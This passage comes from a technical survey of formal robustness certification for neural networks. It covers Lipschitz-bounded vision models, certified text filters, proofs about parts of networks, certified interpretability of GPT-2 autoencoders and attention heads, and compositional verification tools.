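|---|---|---|
| Normalisation that divides by the spread | Subtracting the mean without dividing | The spread can be close to zero, which makes the constant huge |
| GELU activation, with a constant of about 1.12 | An activation that outputs the larger and the smaller of two signals | Its constant is 1 |
| Feed-forward block | A linear convolution with a skip connection | Its constant has a tighter bound |
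| Ordinary final layer | A normalised final layer | It helps when there are many classes |

The skip connection in the third row adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer multiplies a signal by −0.5, the block computes x − 0.5x = 0.5x and has Lipschitz constant 0.5. Adding the constants of the skip connection and the layer would give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because the sum ignores the cancellation, much as interval bounds do. Since this block is linear, a program can treat it as one matrix.

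The training loss includes the network's Lipschitz constant and penalises any class whose score comes too close to that of the correct class. The network therefore needs both a small constant and large margins, and both requirements limit how closely it can fit the data. Menon and colleagues found that this kind of training strongly regularises the model.

The certificates may be unsound for two reasons. First, Menon and colleagues found the constants with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. Every estimate before convergence is too low, so the program has to run enough steps. Second, they multiplied the final constant by one minus the dropout rate, where dropout randomly switches off neurons during training. This is valid only if the finished network scales its signals down by the same factor.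 Common software instead rescales the signals during training and leaves them unchanged afterwards, in which case the reduced constant would be too small.

### What LipShiFT gains and loses

Menon and colleagues compared LipShiFT with earlier networks at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Some of the networks were also trained on artificially generated images. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly, followed by the share certified.

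| Network | How it combines information across the image | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | Convolution | 2 million | 77.0% / 60.0% | – |
| CertViT | Attention with a Lipschitz constant | 41 or 91 million | 75.1% / 33.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shift | 49 million | 71.8% / 63.2% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, generated images | Shift | 49 million | 73.6% / 65.2% | – |
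| CHORD LiResNet, generated images | Convolution | 49 million | 87.0% / 78.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

Replacing attention with the shift nearly doubled the certified share on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 2.3% to 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy relative to CertViT. But on CIFAR-10 the convolutional network of the same size beats LipShiFT by about 13 percentage points in both ordinary and certified accuracy, and the generated images account for only about two of the points between it and plain LipShiFT. GloRo, with 25 times fewer parameters, classifies more images correctly and certifies almost as many.

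The shift also removes attention, the main feature of a transformer. Attention weights depend on the image, so a patch can draw information from any other relevant patch, whereas a shift moves values between neighbouring patches in the same way for every image. Menon and colleagues call LipShiFT transformer-based, but without attention it keeps mostly the transformer's layout, which shows no advantage over convolutions on these image tasks.

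These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for box-shaped perturbation sets. A Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 lets one colour value change by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values change by about 0.65 of a step each. The box of radius 1/255 lets every value change by up to one step.

### Whether the certified model is still the one people wanted

One objection to all these changes is that a proof about a smaller transformer with different layers doesn't establish that the original is safe. Extending the proof to the original would require a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ on every input in the perturbation set. Finding that bound means certifying a system that contains the original transformer, which is the problem the changes were meant to avoid.

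The usual argument for changing a model so that it can be certified is that people can then use the certified model itself. This holds for the learned index and for LipShiFT, which do the whole task. The argument is weaker for small images, where convolutional networks are better and can also be certified. It fails for the drone, because the controller can fly it but the ReLU network that imitates the physics cannot replace the physics. None of these certified networks comes close to replacing a large language model, because they are small image classifiers, controllers and database tools.

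One proposal, from the competition's text benchmark safeNLP, is to keep the large model and put a small certified one in front of it as a filter. One of the benchmark's two classifiers detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and reads 30 numbers that a language model computes from the sentence. Each proof must cover the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of generated variants of a test sentence, all with the same meaning.

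α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases in 2026, within 20 seconds each. It proved 418 and found counterexamples in 662, although the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside such boxes. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any real sentence, so the filters may be more reliable than that figure suggests. The proofs start from the 30 numbers and do not cover the language model that produces them.

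## What does a proof about only part of a network establish?

The safeNLP proofs cover a small classifier but not the transformer that supplies its input. Researchers have produced several such sub-network proofs because certifiers can handle some layers of a transformer but not all of them together. The usefulness of such a proof depends on which layers it covers and how the researchers chose the set of inputs to those layers.

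### The missing step

Write the network as g(h(x)), where h stands for the layers before some cut and g for the layers after it. Let X be the perturbation set, and let h(X) be the set of all values that h produces from inputs in X. A proof about the whole network then takes two steps:

1. Find a set B and prove that h(X) lies inside B.
2. Prove that g has the required property everywhere on B.

If h contains many products, the certifier's bounds on h(X) are often vacuous, so it can't do step 1. A proof of step 2 alone holds only for inputs whose hidden values are in B. Running h checks this for one input, but it can't check every input in X, which usually contains infinitely many.

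For example, let g(z) = 0.3 − z, and suppose the property is that the output stays above zero. On B = [0, 0.25] the output is at least 0.05, so step 2 holds. The table combines this g with two different gates, for x between 0 and 1.

| h(x) | True range of h | Upper bound on h from McCormick planes | Lowest output of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | [0, 0.25] | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| x(1.2 − x) | [0, 0.36] | 0.6 | −0.06 |

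The whole network has the property with the first gate but not with the second, even though the proof about g is correct and identical in both cases. The certifier can't complete step 1 for either gate because both of its upper bounds exceed 0.25, so it can't distinguish the network that has the property from the one that doesn't.

Choosing B by running the network on samples does not guarantee that B contains every value that reaches g. The second gate outputs 0, 0.2 and 0.2 at x = 0, 0.2 and 1, which gives the box [0, 0.2]. The output of g is at least 0.1 on that box, but the network fails at x = 0.6, where the gate's output lies outside it.

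A counterexample to g on B is a hidden value, and it disproves the property for the whole network only if some input in X produces it. A proof about g therefore carries over to the whole network when B contains h(X), and a counterexample is sure to carry over when B lies inside h(X).

A proof about h alone needs no assumption, because the user has specified X. It establishes a fact about the hidden values for every input in X, but not what the later layers do with those values.

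### Boxes around sentences

In safeNLP, h is Sentence-BERT, the transformer that turns each sentence into numbers, and g is the small classifier. Ideally, X would contain every sentence with the same meaning as the test sentence. Nobody can list those sentences, so B is the smallest box around a set of generated variants.

A proof on B guarantees the right answer for those variants, but running the classifier on each of them would establish the same thing. The proof adds information only about other sentences whose numbers also fall in the box, and it doesn't show which sentences those are. A program could check whether an incoming sentence's numbers lie in the box, but running the classifier on them takes about as little computation.

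A new rewording falls outside the box if any of its 30 numbers is higher or lower than in every generated variant. If there are 20 variants and the new sentence comes from the same process that produced them, each of its numbers has a 2 in 21 chance of setting a new extreme. If the 30 numbers varied independently, the sentence would fall outside the box 95% of the time, or 45% of the time with 100 variants. The numbers are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but people also reword sentences in ways the generator doesn't produce, which would raise them.

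### Comparing a layer with its replacement

Some researchers try to explain language models by training simpler networks that imitate single layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running vector for every token. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this vector from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder has the same form but imitates the feed-forward part of a layer. Researchers label the features and use them to explain the model's behavior, which makes sense only if the replacement computes nearly the same thing as the original.

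Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a model's strongest features stay the same when the wording of a prompt changes. In one example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight strongest features had to do with biology. They built a set around the model's internal vectors for variants of the request, such as "somebody" in place of "someone". An attack found a point in that set where none of the four biology features was in the top eight. The attack searched the set rather than real sentences, so the point may not match any wording.

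They then try to certify a limit on the mismatch between the original network and its replacement. The two are δ-equivalent on a box B of inputs if no entry of their outputs differs by more than δ for any input in B. To prove this, the certifier runs both networks side by side, subtracts one output from the other and bounds the result.

If the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's by at most δ in each entry throughout B, a proof about the transcoder also gives bounds on the original layer. Certifying a small stand-in model without such an error bound proves nothing about the large one. Suppose a certifier proves that one entry of the transcoder's output is at least 0.4 throughout B. If δ is 0.3, the same entry of the original layer's output is at least 0.1. If δ is 0.5, the lower bound is only −0.1, which doesn't show that the entry is positive.

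Ladner and Althoff built their boxes from samples, like those in safeNLP. In each of 1,000 sentences, they chose one word with many dictionary senses. They replaced words before it with synonyms or had a model rephrase the sentence, and recorded the chosen word's vector in every version. B is the smallest box around those vectors. They tested the replacements on 200 of the sentences.

The replacement networks are wide (GPT-2's have 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers), but each has only one non-linear layer between two linear ones. The program can therefore multiply the slopes of the relaxation into a single 768 × 768 matrix without storing a set with 24,576 dimensions. This cuts time and memory by a factor of 32. The median check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

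For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the program certified a typical δ below 1. Ladner and Althoff note that the paraphrases shift the model's vectors by about that much. Both the certified δ and the largest mismatch an attack could find rose in later layers, so loose bounds are not the only cause. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the certified mismatch cut δ by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, with a small loss in accuracy on unchanged sentences. Even then, the certifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, since it changes its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that swap a single synonym.

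The certified comparisons cover both autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2, but only autoencoders for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen-based models. An autoencoder should return its input unchanged, so the certifier compares it with the identity function. That proof includes no layer of the language model, which is used only to set the box of inputs. The feed-forward layers of Llama and Gemma contain gates, while GPT-2's do not, so the certified comparisons leave out the language models' own gates as well as their attention.

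Some of the autoencoders contain switches. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of 131,072 features, so whether it keeps a given feature depends on all the others. If the box is wide, the certifier can't determine which features the autoencoder will keep. The table gives median results for layer 1.

| Variants used to build the box | Features with an undecided switch | Largest mismatch an attack found | Certified δ |
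|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rephrased by a model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The certified limit is 4 times the attack's result in the first row and 10 times in the last.

Ladner and Althoff limit their proofs to single layers for two reasons. Certifiers can enclose the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, but the resulting sets often become too wide to be useful. The whole model may also be too large to handle in one query.

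### Findings about attention heads

Interpretability researchers also describe what individual attention heads do, usually based on particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to extend such findings to every input in a perturbation set. They certify that the token with the most attention stays the same, that chosen tokens keep at least a given share of the attention, or that the attention stays about equally concentrated.

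Each entry of every token's vector can change by up to ε right after the embedding step, which turns tokens into vectors. The typical ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the allowed changes do not include any change of wording.

Only the embedding comes before a head in the first layer, so the proof needs no assumption about incoming values. The method writes each attention score as a polynomial in the perturbation instead of using McCormick planes, and subtracts one score from another before bounding anything, so shared terms cancel. Rewriting x(1 − x) as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² gives a similar gain, because the certifier can then use the fact that a square is never negative. The program can also skip the softmax, because it only has to compare scores to find which token gets the most attention.

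Earlier work identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to a previous copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. Without perturbation, head 10 behaved as described in all 60 and head 1 in 36.

| ε | Head 10, share certified | Head 1, share certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

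The figures for head 10 at the two smaller radii come from valid proofs about its attention. An uncertified head may still be stable, so the difference between the heads need not be a difference in robustness, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it. GPT-2 normalises the vectors before computing the scores. This adds an error term to the polynomial, and the error may affect the two heads differently.

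A stable attention pattern also may not matter to the output. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny model with two heads per layer to spot repeated tokens. At ε = 0.02, the program certified 97% of the top-attention checks for one head and 72% for the other. The model could do without the more stable head, because the task requires attention that changes with the input. When they used the certificates to decide which head to remove, the pruned models averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% when they used gradient size.

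### When a certificate rests on sampling

Reaching deeper layers was harder because carrying the polynomial sets through each layer adds error terms, which later products multiply together. On GPT-2's second layer, this approach certified 0% of cases. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the unperturbed input, plus a remainder for the approximation error.

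The result is sound only if the remainder is at least as large as the worst approximation error over the whole set. Zhang and colleagues estimated this error from how much the network's slopes changed at 30 sampled points, then multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the program certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then changed. They raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2, and attacks found no further violations in 450 cases. That is reassuring, but a certifier that relies on a sampled maximum can report a false property as proved.

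They also derived a remainder that needs no sampling, and argue that soundness is preserved because the sampled remainder is always smaller. This does not follow, because a true error of at most 1.15 may still be larger than the sampled remainder of 0.0046. The table compares the two remainders on a small synthetic transformer at ε = 0.005.

| Layers replaced by the approximation | Remainder valid for every input in the set | Sampled remainder, with safety factor |
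|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 10.74 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 124.68 | 0.061 |

The valid remainder grows about tenfold with each layer, and even the smallest is 230 times the perturbation radius. Using it would probably make most of the certificates vacuous, so the deeper results depend on the sampled version. The next table separates these results from the real proofs. The share of cases where an attack finds no change is an upper limit on the share that any sound certifier could certify.

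| Result | ε | Certified | No change found by attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 1 of 12 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | Proof |
| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled remainder |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | Sampled remainder |
| BERT-tiny, attention in layer 2 of 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | Sampled remainder |
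| BERT-tiny, predicted sentiment | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% | Sampled remainder |
| GPT-2 small, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40.0% | 90.0% | Sampled remainder |

In the last row, the program rules out most of the 50,257 possible next tokens partly by sampling how far the final hidden vector can move, so the result does not certify the whole 124-million-parameter language model. Proving a limit on that movement would require bounding all 12 layers.

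### Joining partial proofs

Software engineers have long verified large systems piece by piece. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier proves that each component behaves correctly if its inputs satisfy an assumption, and that the other components guarantee that assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this method for systems that contain neural networks and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

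Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, applied the idea inside a single network. Their program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into pieces and uses an existing certifier on each. The assumption at each cut is a box, and CoVeNN finds it as follows:

1. It computes wide but sound bounds on each piece's output, starting from the input set, and tries to prove the property on the last piece. If that works, the proof is complete.
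2. Otherwise it searches for the largest and smallest values that each piece actually produces. This gives a narrow box that may miss some values.
3. It picks a box between the wide one and the narrow one, and asks the certifier to prove that the piece's output stays inside.
4. If the proof falls short, it widens the box by the shortfall. For example, if the certifier was asked to prove y ≥ −3 and could prove only that y + 3 ≥ −1, CoVeNN uses y ≥ −4.
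5. It passes the proved box to the next piece, tries the last piece again, and repeats for up to four rounds.

CoVeNN uses sampling only to find places to look, and every box it passes on comes with a proof. The boxes in safeNLP and the interpretability work have no such proof.

Duong and colleagues tested 20 properties on each of seven networks, using a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The networks were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image and rebuild it, and ResNets, which classify images. The table gives the number of properties proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its certifier in these tests, and the column without refinement gives the results after step 1 alone.

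| Network | Parameters | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE, wide | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 113,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 230,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 348,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 706,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
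| Total of 140 | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

On their own, the two certifiers often ran out of memory on the larger networks, so much of the gain comes from each piece fitting in the processor's memory. The largest ResNet has 110 convolutional layers and about a million neurons, and CoVeNN cut it into three pieces. With α,β-CROWN as its certifier, CoVeNN proved 59 properties. Duong and colleagues attributed part of the shortfall to α,β-CROWN's weaker support for a type of layer in the VAEs.

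None of these networks contains attention. Duong and colleagues point out that boxes at the cuts work with any activation function. This guarantees that the proof is sound, but its bounds may be loose.

### Writing down a condition on a hidden value

Joining proofs made by different tools requires a common way to state what each one proved. Certifiers usually read their tasks in a format called VNN-LIB, whose first version could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that can name the result of any operation inside a network and describe several networks at once.

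A VNN-LIB query is a list of conditions, and the certifier has to decide whether any input satisfies them all. It proves a property by showing that no input satisfies a list that includes the property's negation. Under Roy and colleagues' definitions, the network computes each hidden value z from its input x, so a condition on z restricts which inputs are considered and does not let z vary freely. The table shows how this difference affects partial proofs.

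| Conditions in the query | What the certifier has proved if no input satisfies them |
|---|---|
| x in X, and z outside B | h(X) lies inside B |
| x in X, z in B, and a wrong output | Inputs in X whose hidden value lies in B never give a wrong output |
| g as a separate network, its input in B, and a wrong output | g is correct everywhere on B |

The first statement combined with either of the others proves the property for the whole network. In principle, the second is easier to prove than the third because it leaves out points of B that h never produces, but the certifier has to analyse h to benefit from that. safeNLP uses only the third statement.

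A query that describes several networks also suits comparisons such as those of Ladner and Althoff. Until now people have had to merge the networks into one file first, so the certifier checked a different file from the one that ran in practice. The new format can express every step of a joined proof, but the certifier still has to carry out the hardest one.

### Does joining stop the errors from growing?

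CoVeNN's results don't answer this for products, but small examples show what can happen at a cut.

In the chain of x(2 − x) layers, an input range of [−0.1, 2.1] gave an upper bound of about 22 after five layers, although no output exceeds 1. If the certifier cuts the chain after every layer, one split at x = 1 gives the exact range of the first layer, [−0.21, 1]. The McCormick planes are then exact at the ends of the range in every later layer, so the upper bound stays at 1 at any depth without another split. Joining works here because only one number crosses each cut, and a box around one number loses nothing. A certifier that splits the input of the whole chain at x = 1 gets the same bound, so the cuts reduce the work but don't tighten the bound.

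Suppose a network computes x and 1 − x for x in [0, 1], then multiplies them, and we cut it just before the multiplication. Both numbers that cross the cut have the exact range [0, 1], so refinement can't narrow the box. The box contains the point (1, 1), where the product is 1, so even an exact certifier for the last piece would have to return an upper bound of 1. The true maximum is 0.25, and McCormick planes on the uncut network give 0.5. The cut has made the bound worse, and the error now comes from the box rather than from the relaxation of the product.

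The certifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input before it computes the box. With two equal pieces the bound is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.3. The certifier could also replace the box with a shape that keeps the relation between the two numbers, such as the line on which they sum to 1. Such a shape may be hard to find when the numbers come from a trained network.

A cut between two layers of a transformer resembles this second example. With 128 tokens and a width of 768, 98,304 numbers cross the cut. They are all computed from the same text, and the next attention layer multiplies many pairs of them. In a box with that many dimensions and equal sides, the corners are about 314 times as far from the centre as the middle of each face.

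Ladner and Althoff propose joining proofs about a language model's layers in this way, with a box at every cut. The certified output of one layer would have to fit inside the box assumed for the next. They report that their sampled boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6. They suggest spending more time on tighter bounds, enlarging the boxes or retraining the model.

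Their measurements show how much larger boxes can increase the certified mismatch. They certified the layer-6 autoencoder on boxes of equal width in every direction. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median certified mismatch from 320 to 51,200, and from 95 to 18,100 for the version retrained to have a small certified mismatch. Those networks contain only ReLUs. In a layer with products, the relaxation gap would grow with the square of the radius.

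Joining proofs about parts of a network prevents error growth when a layer maps a box into itself, as Mamba's weighted-average update does. The same box can then be both the assumption and the guarantee at every step, for a sequence of any length. The update still contains products, but no error passes from one step to the next.

Layer normalisation also provides a box that does not grow with depth. Before the trained scale and shift, the entries of a normalised vector sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d, the number of entries. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the earlier layers did. For GPT-2 small the limit is 27.7, while a typical entry has a size of about 1. A certifier could use this box at any depth, but the box contains the normalised vector of every token in every possible text. The certifier would therefore have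 to prove the same prediction for all texts, which no useful model gives.
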